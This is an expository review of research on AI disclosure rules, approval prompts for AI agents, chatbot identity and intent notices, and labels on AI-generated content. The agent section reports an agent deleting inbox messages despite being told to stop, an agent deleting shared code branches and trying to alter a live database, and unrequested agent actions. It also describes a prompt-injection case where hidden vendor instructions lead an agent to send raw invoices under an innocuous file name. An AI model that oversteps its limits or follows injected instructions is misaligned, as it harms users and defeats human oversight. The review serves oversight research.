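All the measures so far take the AI as given, but people also choose which system to use, and they usually can't tell a good one from a bad one in advance. Economists call a product with hidden defects a lemon. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated market to test whether disclosure helps. In the study, 330 online participants each made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. Each time, they could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems.

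Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. The selection changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good system and stay with it. Participants learned immediately whether each answer was correct and earned a small bonus for each correct one.

Some groups saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. A final group, in the market with nine lemons, also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified the good system with certainty.

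The researchers compared people's choices with those of a rational participant who wants to earn as much as possible. Based on earlier studies, they assumed that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time. With three lemons, a system picked at random is right 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 15% = 67.5% of the time, so a rational participant always delegates. With six lemons, a random pick is right 45% of the time, but a pick from the systems with a high accuracy label is right 65% of the time, so a rational participant delegates only when there are labels. With nine lemons, a pick from the labeled systems is right only 34% of the time, so a rational participant delegates only under full disclosure.

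People delegated less when there were more lemons, but they adjusted much too little. Across participants with and without labels, they delegated about 60% of decisions when there were three lemons, 48% when there were six and 33% when there were nine. Those without labels barely improved their estimates of the number of lemons over the 30 rounds, despite constant feedback. This suggests that feedback alone may not teach people when to trust AI.

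Labels did not significantly change how often people delegated, but they did change which systems people chose:

| Lemons among the ten systems | Delegated decisions that went to a lemon, no labels | The same, with accuracy labels | Expected from a random pick among systems labeled accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| 9 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75.0% |

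Erlei and colleagues say that people with labels chose lemons 15 percentage points too often in the market with six lemons and 55 points too often in the market with nine. Those gaps seem to use the wrong baseline, the share of mislabeled lemons among all ten systems. Someone who avoids every low label chooses from a smaller group, where mislabeled lemons make up a larger share. Measured against that larger share, the gaps are about one point and ten points. People used the labels nearly as well as anyone could have, and most of their remaining mistakes came from inaccurate labels or from delegating when they shouldn't have.

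The labels added about 1.2 correct answers per ten decisions with three lemons and 0.8 with six. With nine, the gain from labels was small and not statistically significant, while full disclosure added about three correct answers per ten. But the 30 people given full disclosure in the nine-lemon market delegated only 58% of their decisions, even though they could identify a system that was right 90% of the time. They got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than if they had always delegated to it. They may have overrated their own judgment or preferred to decide for themselves, but it isn't possible to tell which from this experiment.

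Erlei and colleagues' data only weakly support their suggestion that simple, enforceable disclosure rules may work better than detailed reporting. In the one market where they tested both, the fuller disclosure helped far more. The simulation also left out sellers. Real companies can choose which benchmark to publish, and if most lemons could earn a label, it would no longer help buyers avoid them.

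## Approval prompts for AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks instead of only giving advice. It does this by calling tools, which are operations such as "send message" or "delete file" that other software provides. The usual safeguard is an approval prompt, which pauses the agent before certain kinds of action, shows the user the proposed action and waits for the user to allow or deny it.

The software has to enforce the pause for approval, because an agent may ignore an instruction to wait. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and must ask before doing anything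 outside it. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the user can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session.

Approving an agent's actions involves far more decisions than reviewing a single recommendation, such as a credit score, and those decisions interrupt other work. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI in which 720 of 10,000 Codex actions would have stopped to wait for a person. Some actions can't be undone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents in which the company's own agent deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction and tried to alter a live database. A user who catches 90% of harmful requests has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of letting through at least one in ten.

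The prompt may also lack the information needed to judge the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so even a user who reads the prompt carefully has no reason to refuse.

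### A simulated day with an agent

Yan tested three ways of giving permission with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each participant supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, covering email and calendar tasks, a trip to the airport and the evening after it. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's stated goals. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user requested. They included buying a $25 lounge pass, reading recent bank transactions and posting publicly that the user was traveling.

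One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance, letting eight go ahead and referring ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set standing rules before the day began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information). Five necessary actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

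| | Approve each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach blocked in total | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), so about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person went through. The gap with automated review was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. People felt about equally in control in all three groups.

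Standing rules can settle a decision in advance only if people choose "allow" or "never", but participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked only overreach, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" and ten chose "never". Under the "ask" rules, participants had to decide on 199 cases of overreach, and they approved 133. Another 15 cases ran automatically under "allow" rules.

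The design blocked less overreach more because of how participants answered the prompts than because of their automatic rules. If they had approved those 199 requests at the first group's rate of 40.3%, about 80 would have gone through. Adding the 15 that were allowed automatically gives 95 of 245, so the design would have blocked 61% of overreach, about as much as requiring approval for each action did. The strictest people may have chosen "never" and left more permissive people to answer the prompts, but this can't explain the gap. It would raise the approval rate, but the automatic blocks count toward the total blocked, which was still lower.

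Yan's data don't show why people with standing rules approved more. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, or seen the prompt as a formality they had asked for.

Not every approval was a mistake. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight. The call counted as overreach because the task didn't require it, but a person who reads a clear description and says yes has arguably authorized the action. Yan also asked participants beforehand how they would want an assistant to handle such actions. Outcomes under standing rules were not reliably further from these preferences than outcomes under automated review. The experiment therefore shows that standing rules were less effective at keeping the agent to its assigned task, which is a narrower failure than acting against the user's wishes.

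The sample was small, and 19 of the 35 people with standing rules joined after Yan had begun recruiting for that group alone. Those later recruits did not create the gap between standing rules and approving each action, which was 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2) among the 94 participants from the initial random assignment. The designs also differed in several other ways, including when people decided, how broad each decision was and how many actions they saw, so writing rules may not be what made people more permissive. The sessions averaged about 11 minutes and did not put participants' own money or messages at risk.

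### Approval rates in deployed coding agents

Anthropic reported in an earlier post that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. The automated reviewer that Trębacz and colleagues describe also approved 99% of the requests in their snapshot (713 of 720). The more important measure is whether people reject the few requests they should.

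To test whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

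Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with its own product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it chose at random when to show the dangerous prompt. If it did not, the testers who had seen 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Still, the result would have to be wrong by a very large factor for manual approval to look reliable.

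Yan's participants blocked far more overreach than the testers did, about 60% when they approved each action. They saw plain-language descriptions instead of commands, and seven of their 18 requests were overreach, while each tester saw one dangerous command among many routine ones.

Many users avoid the prompts. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and many of these rules are broad enough to permit almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and users' files, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of them.

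These developers moved toward "allow", while Yan's participants overwhelmingly chose "ask". This may be because Yan's participants wrote their rules before seeing any prompts, and "ask" seems like little trouble until people have to answer hundreds of them.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other apps. Auto mode blocks risky actions and usually lets the agent look for another route. The model in Yan's experiment instead referred risky actions to a person. It flagged all seven cases of overreach, but participants approved 46% of them. Blocking everything the model flagged would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 necessary actions. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far,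 and the company still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Habituation and the security-warning precedent

Research on habituation, the weakening of a response to a prompt or warning as it is repeated, long predates AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell, *Trained to Accept?*, as evidence that people accept consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate. They also cite a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues in which few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. But a large 2013 field study of browser security warnings, by Akhawe and Felt, found that a warning's effect depends strongly on its design.

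The closest field evidence for agents concerns pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents over seven months. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and comments on the code became fewer and shorter. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

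Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, mainly because comments declined as approvals rose. But the makers updated the agents during the study, which may have improved the code, and better code would also attract fewer comments. The study did not measure how many defects the reviewers missed, so the data are consistent with both explanations.

Developers' own reports suggest that the problem is specific to prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Among the other developers, 67% said so, and the difference was not statistically significant. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more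 likely to say they often approved actions this way (70%) than those who had not (43%).

People may get used to agent prompts either faster or more slowly than they do to browser warnings and consent notices. A browser warning appears when the software has detected something suspicious, but an agent's prompt appears for every action of a certain type, so harmless prompts are much more common and habituation may be faster. But consent notices are nearly identical across websites, while an agent's requests vary and concern the user's own files and money, which could hold people's attention for longer. People also learn from losing a folder to a careless click in a way they don't from accepting a tracking cookie.

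Reducing the number of prompts does not necessarily restore attention either. In Yan's experiment, automated review cut the prompts from 18 to ten, seven of which concerned overreach, but people approved overreach no less often than when they saw all 18. The session may have been too short for fatigue to set in.

Habituation also makes it harder to learn rules from users' behavior. Yan suggests that software could detect repeated approvals of similar actions, such as messages to the same recipient, and propose a narrow standing rule. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If so, a rule based on those approvals would keep allowing actions that the user had approved without much thought.

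### Prompts that give people something to check

Hossain and colleagues tested whether more information improves decisions. They assigned each of 80 volunteers to one of four prompt designs, and each person judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
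| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

For example, the consequence summary stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. Organizing them produced a further reduction of 7.9 points after adjustment, but the 95% credible interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so organizing them may have had no effect.

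Harmful requests are much rarer in real use. If ten of 1,000 requests were harmful and these rates still held, replacing the short description with the consequence summary would stop about three more harmful actions, but it would also block about 58 more legitimate ones and take more than four extra hours of the user's time. The summary could be worthwhile for deleting a database, but hardly for renaming a file.

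Approving larger units of work may take less time. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), an experiment with 48 people, confirming an agent's work at intermediate points reduced completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. Claude Code users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presents. Plans give people more to disagree with, so the gap doesn't measure attention alone, but it shows that the same users will reject an agent's proposals.

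Some oversight also happens without any prompt. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who also set limits in advance, planned jointly with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. Such reviews can miss mistakes, however. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants readily noticed defects that caused visible failures, but they often missed silent ones while remaining highly confident. Even a review that finds the mistake comes too late if the agent has already sent a message or made a payment.

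## Telling people they are talking to an AI

A disclosure gives people information to act on as they choose, without requiring a decision as an approval prompt does. Article 50(1) of the AI Act, as consolidated on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. Providers can omit it if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that the system is an AI, and some systems used in criminal investigations are exempt.

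The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit the exception for "obvious" AI interactions to cases where there is almost no doubt, such as a coding assistant available only to professional developers. A helpdesk chatbot does not qualify. Disclosure in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling the system an "assistant". One prominent notice before the conversation is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, such as AI companions and financial or health advice. AI agents must also disclose whom they are acting for. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

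The guidelines give the purpose of the notice as helping people make informed decisions, avoid over-reliance and adjust their trust in what they hear. An identity disclosure could do this by correcting a false belief about who is speaking. It could also make people more guarded toward a speaker they had already recognized as a machine. If it works only by correcting false beliefs, its effect depends on how common they are:

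average effect = share of people who would otherwise be mistaken × effect of correcting the mistake

Suppose a bank uses a telephone bot to sell loan insurance. If 40% of customers would mistake the bot for a person, and learning the truth makes each of them 10 percentage points less likely to buy, telling customers that it is a bot lowers the overall purchase rate by 4 percentage points. If only 2% would make that mistake, the rate falls by 0.2 points.

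### One chatbot and three disclosures

The most direct test took place in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50(1) took effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults chat with an OpenAI model that argued for a position on one of 60 policy issues. They chose issues on which AI had been fairly persuasive in an earlier experiment. They instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. Participants rated the policy on a 100-point scale before and after chatting for two to six rounds.

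One group saw no disclosure. A second group read on a card that their conversation partner was an AI chatbot and not a person. The card was shown for at least ten seconds, and a banner repeated the message throughout the chat. A third group saw the same card with an intent disclosure added. There they read that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and which position it would argue for, followed by a quotation of the main part of those instructions, including the order to hide its goal. The chatbot had no information about which disclosure a participant had seen.

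| | No disclosure | Identity | Identity and intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 509 | 494 | 497 |
| Average shift toward the chatbot's position | 12.6 points | 13.1 points | 6.3 points |
| Said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Openly disagreed in the chat at least once | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

### What the equivalence test rules out

The shifts in the first two groups differed by half a point, and by only 0.06 points after adjustment for people's initial attitudes and the policy issue. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran an equivalence test with limits of 3.7 points in either direction (a d of about 0.15). The 90% confidence interval, from −1.97 to 2.08 points, lies within those limits, so any effect of the identity disclosure on persuasion was small.

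The test's limits were generous. A reduction of 3.7 points would be 29% of the chatbot's 12.6-point influence, so a disclosure that removed a quarter of the persuasion could have counted as equivalent to no disclosure. The interval was narrower than the test required, and its lower end corresponds to removing about 16% of the persuasion. The experiment is good evidence that the disclosure did not remove a quarter of the chatbot's influence, but it may have removed a tenth, which could still matter in a campaign that reaches millions of people.

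The experiment probably found no effect because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Even without a disclosure, 98% of participants said afterwards that they had talked with an AI chatbot. At most 2% were mistaken or unsure, so even if a notice had eliminated the shift among those people, the average shift would have fallen by only 0.02 × 12.6 ≈ 0.25 points. In effect, the experiment tested whether disclosure makes people more guarded when they already know they are talking to a machine, and it found little sign of that. Equivalence tests also showed that participants rated the chatbot's warmth and manipulativeness similarly with and without the disclosure.

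Most of the identity group noticed the card. Afterwards, 97.8% remembered it, but 29.5% of the group without a disclosure also reported remembering one, so recall probably overstates how many people noticed. Some participants may also have been unsure at first and then worked out from the polished, fact-filled replies that no person was typing. A chatbot that wrote short, casual messages might have left more of them in doubt.

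### Disclosing what the chatbot is for

Adding the intent disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the identity disclosure alone (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 9.3). Participants who saw both disclosures reported mentally arguing against the chatbot more and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They also wrote slightly more messages than the group without a disclosure, so leaving early doesn't explain why they were less persuaded. They found the methods of the campaign behind the chatbot less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it.

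The disclosure had several parts, and the experiment cannot show which of them worked. The order to conceal the goal may have mattered most, since people might forgive a campaigner for having a goal but not for hiding it. A campaign whose chatbot admits its purpose would have no such order to disclose, so disclosing its intent might have a weaker effect. Researchers could test this by telling another group about the goal but not the order to hide it.

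All three groups were also told that the conversation was outreach from "a campaign promoting this policy". The chatbot still shifted attitudes by about 13 points without a further statement of intent. Disclosing whom an agent acts for, as the Commission advises, may therefore have less effect than stating plainly what the agent is trying to achieve.

The researchers wrote an accurate disclosure, but a real campaign would write its own, and could describe a chatbot built to change votes as a service that "answers questions about the policy". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that intent disclosures should be binding and open to audit. They suggest modeling them on the EU's rules on political advertising, which already require advertisers to name their sponsors and explain how they target people, but do not govern chatbots. The effect could also weaken as people get used to such notices.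 It could be stronger outside the study, however, because participants had to complete two rounds of conversation, while real voters could close the window as soon as they read the disclosure.

Another possible problem is that the card told participants what the study was about. Some may have reported a smaller change of opinion to avoid looking gullible, and the researchers measured attitudes only once after the chat. But open disagreement during the chat also doubled, which is harder to explain by how people chose to answer the questionnaire.

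Reducing persuasion isn't always a benefit. An automated fact-check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's claims as accurate, so disclosing its intent mostly made people resist true information. If covert influence is wrong in itself, halving it is a gain even if the claims are true. But people who adjust their trust properly discount false claims more than true ones, and this experiment did not test whether participants did that.

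Making people suspicious of one chatbot can also affect how they see other chatbots. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the stronger of two treatments made people rate the chatbot as less persuasive (d = −0.31). It also slightly reduced their trust in AI chatbots in general (d = −0.10) and made them less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

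### Sales calls from an unrecognized machine

Identity disclosure has had much larger effects where people could easily mistake the machine for a person. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports an early field experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive highly structured sales calls from chatbots or human workers. The customers belonged to a financial services company, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When chatbots identified themselves before the conversation, purchase rates fell by more than 79.7%.

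The calls also became much shorter. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt, and they considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues attribute this to prejudice against machines, since the chatbots were objectively competent, but the chatbots had shown only that they could sell. Customers who bought less may have missed a useful product or avoided one they didn't need, and we can't tell which from the sales figures. The experiment does show that people act on being told they are talking to a machine when they didn't already know it.

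Disclosing later in the call reduced the loss. That option is no longer lawful in the EU, because Article 50 requires the notice by the first interaction. Customers with experience of AI also reacted less strongly, so the effect may have shrunk since 2019 as more people use chatbots.

A later field experiment found a smaller effect, although it measured a different outcome. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, studied 11,000 truck drivers who received calls from the voice chatbot of YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches drivers with loads. Disclosure at the start of the call reduced the probability of a response by around 11%, and drivers hung up more often, according to UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design*. The drivers may have reacted less than the bank's customers because responding to a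 dispatcher is a much smaller commitment than buying a financial product, or because they wanted the work.

In the same experiment, the researchers tried to offset the loss by adding interjections and filler words to the chatbot's speech. This raised the response probability by over 5.6%, the length of conversations by 24.9% and drivers' intention to accept an order by 10.1%. Outcomes improved even when the chatbot also disclosed that it was a machine. Xu and colleagues suggest that the humanlike speech increased trust, and the platform has begun using it. A company can therefore comply with a disclosure rule and still win back some of the lost business by making the machine sound more like a person. This is a serious weakness for a regulator who wants listeners to become more cautious, and checking for the required sentence at the start of the call would not detect it.

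### Arguments attributed to a person

In the sales calls, customers' reactions to the speaker may have mattered more than what the speaker said. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the speaker's identity still matters when the chatbot presents evidence. Each of the 955 participants described a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief that they held, and GPT-4o then argued against it for two rounds. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert".

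Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points on a 100-point scale and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5, with no significant difference between the AI and "expert" labels. Boissin and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, which measures how much better one statistical model accounts for the data than another. It favored a model without the label by more than 500,000 to one. That figure overstates the evidence that the label made no difference, because the simpler model also leaves out the chatbot's conversational style and every interaction between the factors.

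Of the people told they were talking to an expert, 45% clearly described the speaker as human in their comments afterwards, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Those who took the speaker for a human did not change their beliefs significantly more or less than those who suspected an AI.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design and got a different result. Its 554 participants had negative attitudes toward COVID-19 vaccines and held a related conspiracy belief. Some debated the belief with a chatbot labeled as an AI. Others believed the chatbot was a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. To make this believable, the researchers delayed the replies, included occasional spelling mistakes and held sessions only during office hours. Confidence in the belief fell by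 about 7 points with the AI label and about 13 with the human label, a difference of 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 9.2).

Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI label to work better because they thought people would feel less judged by a machine. Instead, participants considered the AI less neutral and more threatening to their freedom to decide. The researchers suggest that people pay more attention to the source when a topic affects their own health, and that people have become warier of chatbots since Boissin and colleagues collected their data.

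The more convincing deception may also explain part of the gap. If a human label adds 6 points among people who believe it, and only 45% believed it in the earlier study, that study's average difference would have been 0.45 × 6 = 2.7 points. A study of that size could barely have detected this difference.

But Ballot and colleagues also excluded 87 people, all in the human-label group, who doubted that they were talking to a human. This left around 180 people in that group. If the excluded people did not change their minds at all, including them would lower the group's average shift from 13 points to about 9, close to the 7 points with the AI label. If they shifted by 7 points, the average would be about 11. The excluded people resembled the others in age, education and initial belief, but they may have differed in how open they were to persuasion, so the true difference between the labels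 is probably smaller than reported.

Both studies compared a true description of the speaker with a false or misleading one, so the effect of disclosure should be larger than it would be in a comparison with a chatbot that simply doesn't identify itself. In both, the chatbot was also arguing against poorly supported beliefs. If the result of Ballot and colleagues holds up, telling people that a chatbot is an AI makes it less able to correct medical misinformation as well as less able to spread it.

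### Advice that people want to follow

An identity disclosure can also fail when it tells people something new. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), participants rolled a die in private and reported the result. The researchers paid a randomly chosen tenth of them, with pay rising from £0.50 for a reported one to £3 for a six. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest reports average 3.5 over a large group, so a higher average reveals lying.

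Before reporting, most of the 1,817 participants read a short text that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. People had written half of the texts, and GPT-J, an early open-source language model, had generated the rest after further training on the human ones. The researchers screened both kinds in the same way to keep their quality similar. Some participants learned whether a person or an AI had written their text, and others did not. A separate group read no text.

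Advice to be dishonest increased lying, whether it came from a person or from the AI. Advice to be honest had no effect. Telling participants the source did not detectably change their behavior. The experiment had about 200 people in each of its nine groups, enough to detect fairly small effects, but unlike the chatbot experiment, it did not set a limit on how large an effect of disclosure it could have missed.

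It was hard to guess from the texts whether a person or an AI had written them, so the explanation for the persuasive chatbot, that people already knew it was an AI, does not apply here. Köbis, Leib and colleagues' *Testing Artificial Intelligence Regulation* proposes that people tempted by money look for encouragement to do what pays, and that encouragement from an AI is good enough. The failure of the honest advice supports this account, because if participants had followed the advice out of trust, the honest texts should have worked too. In the sales calls, by contrast, customers were not looking for an excuse to buy something they already wanted, and learning that the caller was a machine gave them a reason to end the conversation.

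The experiment did not test the effect of disclosing a writer's intent. The people who wrote the dishonest advice knew they could earn a £3 bonus if a reader reported a six, but they were not allowed to mention it. Participants who learned the source were told only whether a person or an AI had written the text, not that the human writers could gain from the lie.

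## Labels on AI-generated content

Telling people in live chat that they were talking to a machine changed little, probably because nearly everyone already knew. People scrolling through a feed often can't tell who or what made a picture or a text, so a label there may give them new information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say their chatbot experiment does not settle whether such labels help.

### Marks for software and labels for people

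Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, such as metadata or an invisible watermark, so that software can detect them. According to Reed Smith's *Always read the label*, the duty applies only where marking is technically feasible, and tools that merely assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the input are exempt.

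Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act requires those who use AI systems to disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and falsely appear authentic or truthful. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. A voluntary code of practice offers separate icons for deepfakes, content made entirely by AI and content partly altered by AI, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary code of practice*.

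The Act exempts individuals acting in a purely personal capacity. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues note in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) that this could exempt a large share of the people who post deepfakes on social media. Platforms have no direct duty to label deepfakes either. The EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent marking only as one measure the largest platforms can take against systemic risks.

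China's rules, in force since September 2025, are broader. According to *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026), they require both visible labels and hidden metadata on all AI-generated text, audio, images and video. They also penalize people who remove labels or label human-made content as AI-generated.

A machine-readable mark helps viewers only if a platform reads it and shows them a label. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded 17 images and videos from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Fifteen of the files carried detectable marks, but the platforms labeled only 36 of the 59 uploads. Instagram labeled 14 of 17 and X labeled seven of 17. AI systems already on the market had until December to comply with the marking duty, but late compliance explains few of the missing labels because most of the files already had marks. The platforms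 also removed most of the original marks, which makes the content harder to recognize as AI-generated if someone downloads it and reposts it elsewhere.

The researchers also examined 500 public posts by hand. They had found 400 of these with search terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and they identified 43 deepfakes among those 400. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform label. With so few deepfakes, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 20% to 47%. The researchers counted only posts with clear signs of manipulation, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes.

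### Labels about origin and labels about harm

A label can disclose how content was made or warn that it may mislead. The AI Act requires only disclosure of origin. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Participants said how likely they were to share or otherwise engage with the post and, after an unrelated task, rated how much they believed its claim.

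In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for "manipulated" and 0.23 for "false". Only the labels that did not mention AI made people less willing to share the post. The AI label's estimated effect on sharing was −0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.08), which is consistent with no effect or a small reduction. In the second experiment, a label saying the image was AI-generated and could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34 standard deviations. Effects on sharing were generally weaker in that experiment, so the evidence that warnings about harm reduce sharing comes mainly from the first.

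Fact-checkers' warnings have a better record. Martel and Rand found in 2024 that the warnings reduce belief in the labeled content and sharing of it. Wittenberg and colleagues note that they generally work even on people inclined to dismiss them as biased. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that labeling false headlines as false lowered their accuracy ratings by 0.58 points and willingness to share them by 0.52.

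Those results may not apply to AI labels, because fact-checkers judge the claim itself. Consider an invented feed of 1,000 posts. AI made 200 of them, 20 of which are misleading, and people made the other 800, 40 of which are misleading. If fact-checkers are accurate, a reader who distrusts every post they flag makes no mistakes. A reader who distrusts every post with an AI label wrongly doubts 180 honest posts to avoid 20 misleading ones, and gets no warning about the 40 misleading posts that people made. In the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, every image was AI-generated and misleading, so participants were always right to distrust a labeled image.

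### Labeled text can still persuade

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tested a label on text in mid-2024 with a representative sample of 3,861 British adults. Participants read an article about a universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. About half read a version that ended with a line identifying it as generated by ChatGPT.

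The label reduced the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, or 4% of the scale's range. It also reduced interest in learning more about the policy, by 3% of the range. It had no significant effect on support for the policy (−0.02 points, p = 0.62) or on general concern about online misinformation (−0.01 points, p = 0.74). The researchers did not measure behavior, such as whether people shared the article or looked up its claims.

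The researchers also asked about support only once, after everyone had read the article, so they couldn't measure how much the article had changed people's views. If it had changed few minds, there was little influence for the label to reduce. People saw the label only after they finished reading, when they may already have formed a view.

The effect on perceived accuracy may have shrunk since then. A random half of the participants first read a short explanation of generative AI, and the label's effect was 0.16 points weaker among them. This implies that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points without the explanation and 0.08 with it. Just over half of those who received the explanation said they had heard little or nothing about generative AI in recent months, and fewer people could say that today.

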